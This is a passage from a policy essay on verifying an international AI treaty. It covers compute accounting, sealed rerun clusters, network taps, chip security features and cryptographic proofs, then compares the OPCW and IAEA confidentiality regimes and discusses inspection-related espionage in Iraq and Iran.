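The operator hands over the fingerprints first, so it can't alter the record once it knows which parts inspectors will pick. Suppose the chips spent an hour training a forbidden model while the operator declared that they were answering questions. The record would need an hour's worth of replies that the declared model really would have given, and producing them would use up the chip time that the operator wanted to hide.

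Inspectors can then add up the chip time. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The data centre with 32,000 H100s in the earlier example has about 23 million chip-hours a month. A training run at the 10^24 limit needs about 560,000 of them, or half that with low-precision arithmetic, so the operator has to account for roughly 98 or 99 per cent of the month's chip-hours.

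A fairly small number of random checks can meet that standard. Under the sampling formula used for racks, 1,000 clean checks give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the records are false. If every record covers the same amount of chip time, the false records could account for at most about 69,000 chip-hours. That is an eighth of what the forbidden run would need, or a quarter if the run used low-precision arithmetic. The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of records, but 0.3 per cent of the records covers more chip-hours at a larger site.

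### How much a thousand answers can give away

Each test result, a match or a mismatch, discloses at most one bit of information, and a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. Even if inspectors ran 1,000 tests a day and could turn every result into a piece of the model, they would need about 22 million years to copy it. Limiting inspectors to these results protects the model far better than rules about searching bags or capping cables.

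The limit holds only if the cluster releases nothing else. If it can also fail to give an answer, each test has three possible outcomes, and 1,000 tests can carry nearly 1,600 bits. A machine might be rigged to fail as a signal, so Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before investigating. The timing of a result could also carry information, which is a reason to release results on a fixed schedule.

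The number of bits also doesn't measure how important the information is. A typical encryption key is 256 bits long, so three would fit into 1,000 bits, and one key might decrypt far more secret data. A single bit could reveal whether a certain general's name appears in the training data. Both sides therefore have to agree on the question as well as the length of the answer, and any key that still protects something should stay out of the cluster.

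### What Article VII would need to add

Article VII(1)(e) of the MIRI report draft lets the inspectorate require operators to declare their workloads. Article VII(1)(f) allows the "rerunning of declared workloads, coordinated by the CTB". The draft doesn't specify who chooses the samples, where the rerun takes place, who holds the data or what results are released. The CTB could read the clause as permission to copy the data to its own computers and examine it there, or it could use a sealed cluster that releases only one bit.

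The choice matters more in this draft than in most treaties because the CTB must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If it receives only matches and mismatches, it has little to pass on. An annex could set this limit in a sentence or two.

Even then, rerunning would add to the drafts' other powers. Article IV would still entitle officials to read the training code and request checkpoints. A program inside the sealed cluster could replace some of that reading by checking whether the code used only techniques on the CTB's whitelist, without a rival's engineer seeing the code. This would work well for fixed rules, such as a limit on operations, but less well for a method that nobody had classified, which a person would probably have to examine.

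The CWC's restricted sample tests apply the same principle in a modest way. Under the Additional Protocol's standard, a sealed test could replace a closer inspection only if it gave the agency credible assurance.

### Rerunning workloads

Repeating a model's computation on a different computer can give a slightly different result, because chips round their numbers and the order of additions therefore matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can eventually change a word in the reply.

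Cankaya proposes that the operator record what determines the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes constantly during inference. Cankaya has reproduced the exact results of one small open model, Qwen3 4B, in software that imitates the original chip. Inspectors could also accept small differences and use a statistical test, though every tolerated difference leaves the operator a little room to hide something.

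A reader commenting on the overview objected that exact repetition would burden every piece of software in the data centre and that any update could prevent it. Cankaya replied that standard inference software already gives repeatable results. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it. Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem and would start with inference, relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

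This order of work only partly suits the MIRI drafts. Most data centres would be allowed to run old models but not to train new ones, and an inference check can show that they are complying. Checking the approved training runs, whose code and data are the most sensitive, would have to wait for the harder method.

Proposals differ on where to put the sealed cluster. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states build, maintain and guard together, with neither able to see the data inside. Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computers for partial reruns as "a tall order". Cankaya would instead put small clusters inside the operator's own building, perhaps as little as three racks in all, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The operator's state, the inspecting side and a third party would each supply a cluster, and no result would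 come out unless all three agreed. This spares the operator a risky transfer, but every data centre needs its own guarded room. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from such a room could matter, because machines built by the other side are handling the weights.

Rerunning also creates a store of sensitive material that the operator might not otherwise have kept. The operator has to keep the data behind each fingerprint, or be able to recreate it, for as long as inspectors may ask for it. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection at full capacity carries over 1,000 terabytes a day, and some of that would be customers' conversations.

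### Network taps and other monitoring outside the chip

The fingerprints come from a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps to keep records for regulators and police. A tap used under a treaty must record all the traffic for inspectors without revealing any of it to them, even though neither side trusts the other's electronics.

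*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed for this purpose. A glass-fibre splitter with no electronics gives the operator an identical copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The operator recalculates the fingerprints and can see that nothing else is going out. The gateway also standardises the timing and labels of the traffic so that an operator can't use them to carry hidden messages. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs, much as they would when choosing racks at random. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

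The gateway monitors only the connection between the data centre and the outside world. Forbidden work could still run inside the building, but the gateway is meant to make it infeasible for the operator to get the results out unnoticed. This requires somebody to guard the building so that no other connection exists. The design also assumes that the site mainly answers customers' requests. Monitoring a training run would require either enclosing the whole cluster that carries it out or tapping the much faster links between chips.

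Power meters reveal less and are easier to install, but they can't replace a record of the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how far a trusted meter can limit hidden work, but it has to assume that the declared work ran because the meter can't confirm that. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current the chip draws, at a point closer to the chip. These methods work best alongside a rerun, which confirms the declared work while the meter limits how much else the chips could have done.

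Limits on cable speed, which Article VII(4) allows, could supplement these methods. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow link to everything else. They think inspectors could apply such a limit with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code. Inspectors can then tell that no large training run is spread across many such groups, but not what each group is doing.

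### Security features on the chip

The newest AI chips can already keep data encrypted while they work on it and issue a signed statement of which program they ran. With this technology, called confidential computing, two parties can inspect a test program together, run it on data that only one of them holds, and receive only the result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, whose report on six layers of verification is discussed below, think that chip features could ultimately give inspectors the most exact view of what a chip is doing.

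Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange with private data on more than one side. Inspectors have secrets too, since a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack thinks the method could operate at scale today for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it for state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

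The signed statement is only as reliable as the chip that issues it. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a chip designed by Nvidia, and an American inspector would have to trust one designed by Huawei. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They expect a new security feature to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, even if both governments accepted it.

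The MIRI report draft also provides for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely when it can't verify compliance. This would deter cheating, but a government might hesitate to run a hospital system, let alone a military one, on hardware that foreigners could help shut down. Baker and colleagues recommend that such mechanisms require approval from several parties.

### Cryptographic proofs

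A mathematical proof could remove the need for a sealed cluster. The operator proves a statement of this form:

"I know a secret *w* such that *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*."

Here *C* is the published computation, *x* is the question to the model, *y* is its answer and *w* is the model's weights. Inspectors can check the proof on their own computer and learn nothing about *w* beyond what *x* and *y* already reveal. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that events happened without exposing a model's weights or data.

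A developer can prove what a model computed without revealing confidential information, but the proof is slow to produce. Cankaya's overview cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The same chip could process those tokens in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

Random sampling makes this more practical. A hundred chips, or one in 2,000 in a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that under 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. Cankaya extrapolates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much proving for each request.

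Current proof systems still fall short of what a treaty needs. Most require developers to make the model's structure public, which they regard as a trade secret, though researchers have found ways to hide it for simpler kinds of model. The systems also calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so an exact proof has to reproduce the rounding, which takes more computation. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a fallback to use once they mature. A treaty would still need the network tap, because a proof that one computation took place doesn't show that no others did.

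### Who builds the equipment

Inspection equipment is as hard to trust for AI as it was for warheads. The operator has to allow a foreign machine into its most sensitive building, and the inspector has to rely on that machine after the suspect has held it for months. Cankaya notes that arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. An AI inspection needs much more complex equipment because it has to rerun a modern model.

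Most of the designs respond by reducing how much of the system has to be trusted. In Cankaya's version, each side compares results on a small device of its own and runs the heavy calculation on fast commercial chips that it doesn't trust. Those chips receive the question but not the operator's recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't just repeat it. The only components both sides must trust are physical ones they can examine, such as glass splitters and one-way links. Either side could remove one at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

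A mismatch can still have an innocent cause, such as a software bug or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. If one honest record in 10,000 failed and inspectors tested 1,000 a day, they would get a false alarm about every ten days. If they treated each one as a violation, the treaty wouldn't last long, but if they got used to dismissing them, a cheat could hide among the errors. Readers of the overview raised this objection, and Cankaya leaves much of it open. Repeating the test on different hardware would resolve many cases without revealing anything more. For the rest, the two sides need an agreed series of further steps, each of which shows inspectors a little more, so a state that agrees to one-bit answers must also accept that some of them will lead to further disclosure.

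### Are the methods ready?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) group the options into six layers. Three are technical: security features on chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe each layer could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, so the others would still work if one failed. The human layers need the least preparation, but no device filters what a whistleblower or an interviewed engineer reveals, so confidentiality has to depend on narrow questions and rules about who hears the answers.

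Their optimism applies to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run at the MIRI limit is much smaller, so a method that reliably detects the largest projects might miss several runs of that size.

The MIRI drafters, Scher and colleagues, doubt that remote monitoring could withstand a determined state today, because they think current technology probably has weaknesses that would let chip owners get round it. Until the technology matures, they want inspectors on site continuously or the chips switched off. Harack and colleagues sound far more hopeful, and find that states could verify many AI agreements "even without speculative advances in verification technology".

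The two groups are closer than this suggests. The Oxford report's "many" agreements include pooling resources for a common goal, which is much easier to check than a limit on training. For rules about what data centres compute, the core of the MIRI drafts, its verifiability table gives "no" for today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI report, is also one of the Oxford report's 27 authors, though they don't all endorse every claim in it. The published time estimates also overlap.

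| What would be ready | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring hardware outside the chip | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor added to existing chips, designed and tested | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips secure enough for remote monitoring | Two to five years, with weaker versions in months | Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 estimate |
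| Refitting existing chips with that security | A further one to two years | Scher and colleagues |

The disagreement is about which equipment to rely on. MIRI's estimate concerns the chip, while Harack and colleagues expect faster progress from simpler devices beside it. If they are right, inspectors might need to be in the server halls for only a year or two. But the estimate of several months covers designing, building and deploying a device, and finding out whether a hostile government can defeat it may take longer. Baker and colleagues expect that opponents could get around both kinds of device until researchers solve a long list of problems. On present evidence, MIRI's caution seems justified for the first years of a treaty.

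That caution makes secrets harder to protect. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are probably right, but an inspector who walks through a data centre will remember some of what they see, whereas code can be written to retain nothing. A treaty signed soon would therefore expose more secrets in its early years than later, except where operators kept their chips switched off.

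Trials in 2026 have begun to test some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted H100 servers in a research cluster with verification equipment, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which should make its results more useful than a demonstration by the builders. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

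Nearly all of this work is Western, which is a problem because China would have to trust the equipment. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a minimum design: declared workloads, devices added to existing data centres, and a cluster with tightly limited output. They also concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification.

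*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) brings together American, Chinese and other researchers. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary approaches, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. It also considers how the two countries could do research and development that both would trust, since a finished American device delivered to Shanghai would face the same suspicion as a sealed box beside a warhead. There is a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, using their own instruments, before their governments had agreed on how to verify limits on testing.

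## What happens to the information after an inspection

Once inspectors have read training code or walked through a server hall, keeping what they learned confidential depends on the inspectorate's rules for classifying, storing and sharing information and for punishing leaks. The OPCW and the IAEA have run such confidentiality regimes for decades. The two MIRI drafts have only scattered clauses on confidentiality, and their provisions on who may read the inspectorate's files are nearly opposite.

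### How the OPCW handles secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. Under the annex, a state can designate information as confidential if it supplied the information and the information is about that state. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if a leak could harm the state it concerns or how the convention works. The details are in a Policy on Confidentiality, which the OPCW (2017) has revised several times. The policy has three levels of confidentiality, and the last column below lists what might belong at each level under an AI treaty.

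| Level | Harm a leak could do | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the convention | General reports on verification | Number of declared clusters in a country |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished facts about production | Chip types and network layout at one site |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, customer lists | Training code, data and checkpoints |

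A state chooses the confidentiality level of the information it supplies, but it can't use a high level to withhold what the convention entitles other members to see. Every member routinely receives annual declarations and general results, and must protect them according to their level.

Much of the protection comes from collecting less information. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one site may stay locked up there. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Where possible, staff in The Hague store records in a form that doesn't directly identify the site. This would be harder with AI, because a file describing 100,000 chips of one type on one network might identify the owner even if it didn't name them.

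At the OPCW, each job description specifies which confidential information the job requires, and a state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its files. Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, but the annex's own ban on disclosure has no end date.

An AI inspectorate would need longer agreements than the OPCW's, because the MIRI drafts restrict the research that makes old methods obsolete. A method that an inspector saw in the treaty's first year could still be valuable in its tenth. Without those restrictions, if better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, as they have recently, they would cut it 243-fold in five years, and few of today's training tricks would still be worth stealing.

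### Who can punish a leaker

Under the OPCW policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, even an accidental one. The Director-General must investigate when a member state alleges a breach, or when there is enough evidence without an allegation. A company can't demand an investigation, so it has to persuade its government to ask for one. During the investigation, the Director-General can suspend an employee or cut off their access to files.

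Current OPCW staff who leak face the usual disciplinary measures, including dismissal. For former staff, the policy lists written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its Provident Fund. These penalties would be weak deterrents for AI inspectors. Suppose an inspector earning $130,000 a year, the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, stood to lose two years' pay from such a fund. A job at a leading AI developer paying $500,000 a year, the low end of their estimate, would make up the loss in about six months.

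Only a national court can send a leaker to prison. OPCW officials have immunity from prosecution for their official work. The Director-General can waive this immunity after a serious breach, but only once an investigation has established who was responsible and that the leak caused damage. A member state can then prosecute only if its law covers the offence and its courts have jurisdiction. If the leaker has moved to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General can only seek permission to encourage that country to act.

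The OPCW annex also exempts the organisation from liability for its employees' breaches of confidentiality. According to its abstract, *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* describes the regime as different from those of other international organisations, even though OPCW staff have wide access to members' chemical secrets. The policy leaves compensation to individual states.

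When a breach leads to a dispute between a state and the OPCW, the dispute goes to a commission of 20 people, four from each of the convention's five regions. Two states can also bring their own dispute there, but a company can't bring a case. The commission tries mediation first, and if that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Its decision is binding only if two states in dispute have agreed to arbitration. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page, members revised the commission's operating procedures in November 2022.

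Suppose a former AI inspector gave a French developer's training code to a competitor in California. Under rules like these, the developer would have to convince the French government to complain. The inspectorate might take away the inspector's savings and waive their immunity, but it would not owe the developer compensation. The developer could then sue the inspector or the competitor under national law, but it would have to prove that the competitor had used the code, probably by having someone compare the two companies' secret software.

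### The IAEA's shorter rules

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement, requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect business secrets and other confidential material, a phrase also found in the agency's safeguards rules from the 1960s. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person other than its Board of Governors and the staff who need it, and then only as far as their work requires. It may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

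The Additional Protocol gave the agency more information to protect, because states had to tell it about research, factories and plans as well as uranium. The preamble therefore adds technological secrets to the list, as in the Slovenian version reprinted by the legal publisher Tax-Fin-Lex. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" with rules on handling information, staff employment conditions and breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. In a statement reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy when the protocol was new, the agency acknowledged that some of the measures were sensitive and said it was updating its regime.

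The IAEA can discipline or dismiss an employee who leaks information, but a prosecution needs a waiver of immunity and a state with a suitable law, much as at the OPCW. Scher and colleagues therefore overstate the agency's power when they write that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. A company harmed by a leak has no claim against the agency under the safeguards agreement. Its government has more recourse than under the CWC, at least formally, because INFCIRC/153 lets a state claim under international law for damage caused by safeguards and take disputes over the agreement to arbitration.

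Because these remedies are so weak, a company has good reason to keep its documents on site. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule lets a company ask that sensitive information not be physically sent to the IAEA. The NRC weighs the request against the IAEA's duty to protect secrets, and a decision to withhold a document from the public doesn't automatically withhold it from the IAEA.

### Two MIRI drafts, two sets of readers

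Both MIRI drafts borrow from the IAEA. Article X(1)(a) requires precautions, though not every precaution, to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". This requirement applies only to the Information Consolidation division, although the staff who track chips or interview researchers would also learn many secrets. Under Article X(3)(f), challenge inspectors are to pass on only information pertinent to the treaty, but the article doesn't define "pertinent" or name anyone to check the inspectors' judgement.

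| Information | MIRI book draft | MIRI report draft |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a challenge inspection | Pertinent facts go to the 15-member council | Pertinent facts go to the council, which is the United States and China |
| Declared training runs | Stay with the ISIA unless it finds a violation | Go to the United States and China |
| Interviews with researchers | ISIA staff ask the questions and report to the council | American and Chinese officials ask the questions; reports go to the council |
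| Everything else in the inspectorate's files | No automatic sharing | Goes to the United States and China unfiltered |
| Classification levels, staff secrecy agreements, compensation | None | None |

Under Article IV of the book draft, the ISIA may not share information about a declared training run unless it decides that the run violates the treaty. In that case, it must give every member enough information to judge for itself. An honest developer's code should therefore never leave the agency. But if the agency made a mistake, the developer's methods could reach every member government, and the text doesn't give the developer's state a chance to object first. The CWC handles this better, because its inspectorate must, where necessary, make a report less sensitive before sending it out.

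By contrast, Article IV(2)(f) of the report draft requires the CTB to share information about declared runs with the United States and China, whether or not anything is wrong. Article X(4)(b) extends this to everything the CTB receives or generates, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results, and forbids the CTB to filter this information or withhold any of it from either country.

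Scher and colleagues expect that both powers will insist on verification "founded on their own analysis". They also value the redundancy, since one government may notice what the other missed. Another argument for their full-sharing rule is that if the CTB could withhold information, each power would suspect it of hiding evidence to protect the other, and a fight over who decided what to withhold could paralyse the body. Full sharing may be the only arrangement that two rivals with similar access to each other would both trust.

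Other members benefit much less from this arrangement. A Japanese company that reported a training run would in effect be giving its code to the American and Chinese governments, whose companies are its strongest competitors, while Japan would have no right to see code from either country. The council may also invite other governments to its discussions and give them relevant sensitive information, and the text doesn't require it to get consent from the state the information concerns.

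This rule also departs from the precedents the draft cites. The commentary quotes the "every precaution" sentence of INFCIRC/153 but not the next one, which bars the agency from passing what it learns to any state. It also recommends the third-party rule of intelligence services, under which a service that receives a secret may not share it without permission from the service that supplied it. Article X(4)(b) is incompatible with that practice. If Britain gave the CTB evidence of a hidden Chinese data centre, the CTB would have to give China the same evidence, which might identify the source. British officials would probably give the evidence to Washington instead of the CTB.

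The interview rules have a similar gap. Article IX of the book draft lets ISIA staff question researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, then report to the council while keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible. The report draft keeps the confidentiality rule but has American and Chinese officials do the interviewing and auditing, and these officials already work for the governments that the reports are supposed to keep the secrets from.

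Either draft could adopt the OPCW's classification levels, need-to-know rule and breach procedure almost unchanged. But in the report draft, these rules would do little about the largest flow of information, which Article X(4)(b) requires. An annex could keep the two powers' access to evidence of compliance while limiting how they use it, by banning them from passing code to companies and requiring a log of every official who opens a file. It would still be hard to check what an intelligence service did with its copy.

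### American espionage through UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and much of its equipment. For years, Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and many people dismissed the charge as an excuse.

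In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. American officials acknowledged helping the inspectors intercept Iraqi communications and defended this as a response to Iraq's efforts to conceal weapons. The units that Iraq used to hide material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recordings could help both inspectors and anyone planning an attack on him.

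In March the Post, citing American government employees and classified documents, reported a second operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. For about three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The US government never published its own account, so the details rest on the Post's sources.

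Scott Ritter, an American who resigned as an UNSCOM inspector in 1998, alleged that the United States had used the inspections in its efforts to remove Hussein. American officials denied this, and the claim remains disputed. In December 1998, American and British aircraft attacked Iraq, and their targets included security service buildings. The public record doesn't establish whether information from UNSCOM guided any particular strike.

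The inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against a state that obstructs inspections, but do not mention that a member state misused it. Their draft would openly permit part of what damaged UNSCOM, because member states would carry out the inspections with their own staff and intelligence resources. The openness is an improvement, since nobody would be deceived. China would also have inspectors in the United States while American inspectors worked in China, whereas Iraq had no such reciprocal access. But most countries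 in the coalition would have no inspectors in the United States either, and for them the draft repeats the arrangement that the UN abandoned in 1999.

The book draft is closer to Blix's approach. Its inspectors would work for the ISIA, which would receive intelligence from governments but normally not share training information. But the draft doesn't prohibit secondment, and an inspector who expects to return to a national ministry in two years would have reason to please both the ministry and the ISIA.

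### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking information that led to killings. In January 2012, a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iranian diplomats told the UN that the killers might have used information from IAEA inspectors and from UN sanctions lists. Those lists were public, and in 2007 the Security Council had named Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived an attack in 2010, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom attackers killed in 2020. Their attackers would not have needed a leak to identify them. This doesn't rule out a leak in the other cases, but no independent investigation has confirmed that the agency was the source in any of them.

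Iran repeated the charge in June 2025. Shortly before Israel attacked on 13 June, Iranian media claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists. Iranian leaders also blamed the agency, saying that its critical report and its Board's vote on 12 June had given Israel a pretext. After the war, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the president put the law into effect on 2 July. Under the law, any inspection would need approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

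Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November after the IAEA's Board demanded more information. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could no longer verify a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

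The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to member states. Diplomats from any of dozens of governments may be responsible, and the agency can't discipline them. The Chemical Weapons Convention at least makes each state accountable for the information it receives from the OPCW, and investigators can name a state as responsible for a leak.

A state that wants inspectors gone can allege a leak even if none occurred. The allegation is harder to exploit if a credible body can examine it quickly, as the OPCW's Director-General must. The dispute procedure in Article XI of the MIRI drafts is a poor substitute because it directs complaints to another member state rather than to the inspectorate. In the report draft, any complaint would end up before a council of the two governments with the most access to the files.

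### The inspectorate as a target for theft

An AI inspectorate would hold the locations of the world's large AI clusters and the code for every substantial training run in one place, so a thief could get all of it by breaking into one organization instead of dozens of companies. At the 10 megabytes per run assumed earlier, the code for 1,000 runs would total 10 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in eight seconds.

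Hackers have targeted both existing inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW. In 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA, which confirmed that the details had been stolen from an old server. In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers. It had caught them beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot of their car for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. Russia denied that the officers were there to attack the OPCW, which was then working on the case of a former Russian spy poisoned in Salisbury, England.

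An AI inspectorate would face the same intelligence services, which would have AI models to help them look for weaknesses in its network. They could probably make many more attempts to break in for the same money, and the network's defenders would have to stop every one.

The report draft's sharing rule increases the risk of theft, since the CTB, the United States and China would each hold a full set of files. Suppose, for illustration, that each set had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in ten years would be 40 per cent for one set (1 − 0.95^10) and 79 per cent for three (1 − 0.95^30). American and Chinese agencies may guard their files better than an international office could, but each would also have a motive to misuse its own set.

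Article IV(2)(f) promises "robust security practices" without describing any. The surest practice is for inspectors to hold less information. Code can't leak from the inspectors' headquarters if it stays on the developer's premises, as the OPCW allows for sensitive plans. Copies that inspectors need could be kept on machines with no outside connection and given a deletion date, which neither draft requires. A model checkpoint handed to inspectors would need the strictest rules.

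### When secrecy protects the inspectors' mistakes

Strict confidentiality can also keep outsiders from learning that an inspection went wrong, or that a claim about it is false. During the Salisbury case, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, disclosed findings from the OPCW's confidential work and claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different poison. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* quotes the laboratory's reply that its contract kept it from confirming or denying anything. People who knew the claim was wrong had to stay silent until four days later, on 18 April 2018, when the Director-General rebuked Lavrov and explained that the chemical came from a control sample the OPCW had added to check the laboratories' work.

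A dispute over Douma, in Syria, lasted much longer. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, was used as a weapon there in April 2018. Two former inspectors disagreed, and internal documents supporting their view appeared online. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, the OPCW's rules barred staff from speaking to journalists, giving talks or writing about their work. In February 2020, investigators appointed by the OPCW found that both men had breached confidentiality. A further OPCW investigation in 2023 concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinders.

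Douma shows how much secrecy can hurt inspectors even when they are right. Because the OPCW could not easily publish its internal arguments, Russia and Syria could present two dissenting opinions as evidence of a cover-up. The later investigation supports the original finding, so Douma is not a good example of secrecy hiding an error.

The book draft's AI inspectorate, the ISIA, would be open to the same suspicion. If it wrongly cleared a training run, the ban on sharing information would prevent other states from checking the decision. A second team inside the agency could recheck a random sample of cleared runs and publish how often it disagreed, without revealing any code. Scher and colleagues note that confidentiality hasn't stopped the IAEA from publishing regular, detailed reports. Their own draft offers better protection against this danger than the book draft, because two governments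 with opposing interests would see every file. Smaller states would still have to trust that the two had not agreed to overlook each other's violations.

Both drafts also rely on whistleblowers. Article X(2) of *If Anyone Builds It* would protect employees, officials, suppliers and others who report a violation in good faith, and their families, from retaliation. Members would have to offer them asylum, and secrecy contracts could not stop them from reporting. The inspectorate would run confidential reporting channels, which could be anonymous.

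These whistleblower protections cover a report to the inspectorate or to any member state. An engineer in California who suspected a secret training run could therefore take the evidence, including the company's code, directly to the Chinese government and still be protected by the treaty. A narrower rule might protect only reports made through the inspectorate's channel, but some whistleblowers would have good reason not to trust that channel. Neither version clearly protects an inspector who tells the press that the inspectorate has made a mistake.

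The only leak for which either draft provides a consequence is the unauthorized disclosure of a whistleblower's identity, which would count as a violation of the treaty. Even this protection is in doubt in the report draft, because Article X(2)(c) allows the CTB to reveal a name only when strictly necessary, while Article X(4)(b) forbids it to withhold anything from the United States or China. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese violation under their own name, the CTB could not obey both rules. Until an annex exempts whistleblowers' identities from the sharing rule, the engineer would be safer using the anonymous channel, though the details of the report might still reveal who wrote it.

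## Military sites, company rights and national exemptions

Confidentiality rules bind the inspectorate, but governments have also protected their secrets by reserving a right to keep inspectors out, either in their own version of a treaty or in the domestic law that implements it. The United States has done both, and in 2001 it rejected a new set of biological inspections altogether.

### The American exclusion from nuclear inspections

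The US Additional Protocol, in force since January 2009, contains the IAEA's full model text and adds a national security exclusion. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, Article 1.b excludes any case in which inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related places and information. Article 1.c also allows managed access around these activities, so the government can let inspectors near them while limiting what they see.

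The United States alone decides what its national security exclusion covers. *National security exclusion*, a rule for defence contracts, says that the country may declare exclusions "unilaterally" and tells officials to consider past activities as well as current ones. Congress then wrote part of the exclusion into statute. In the U.S. Code, *22 USC 8161* bars declaring or inspecting any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. Another section, *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling*, restricts the swipe samples that IAEA inspectors rely on elsewhere. Before any are taken, the president must report, among other things, that the sampling is necessary to help the agency find undeclared work in a country without nuclear weapons.

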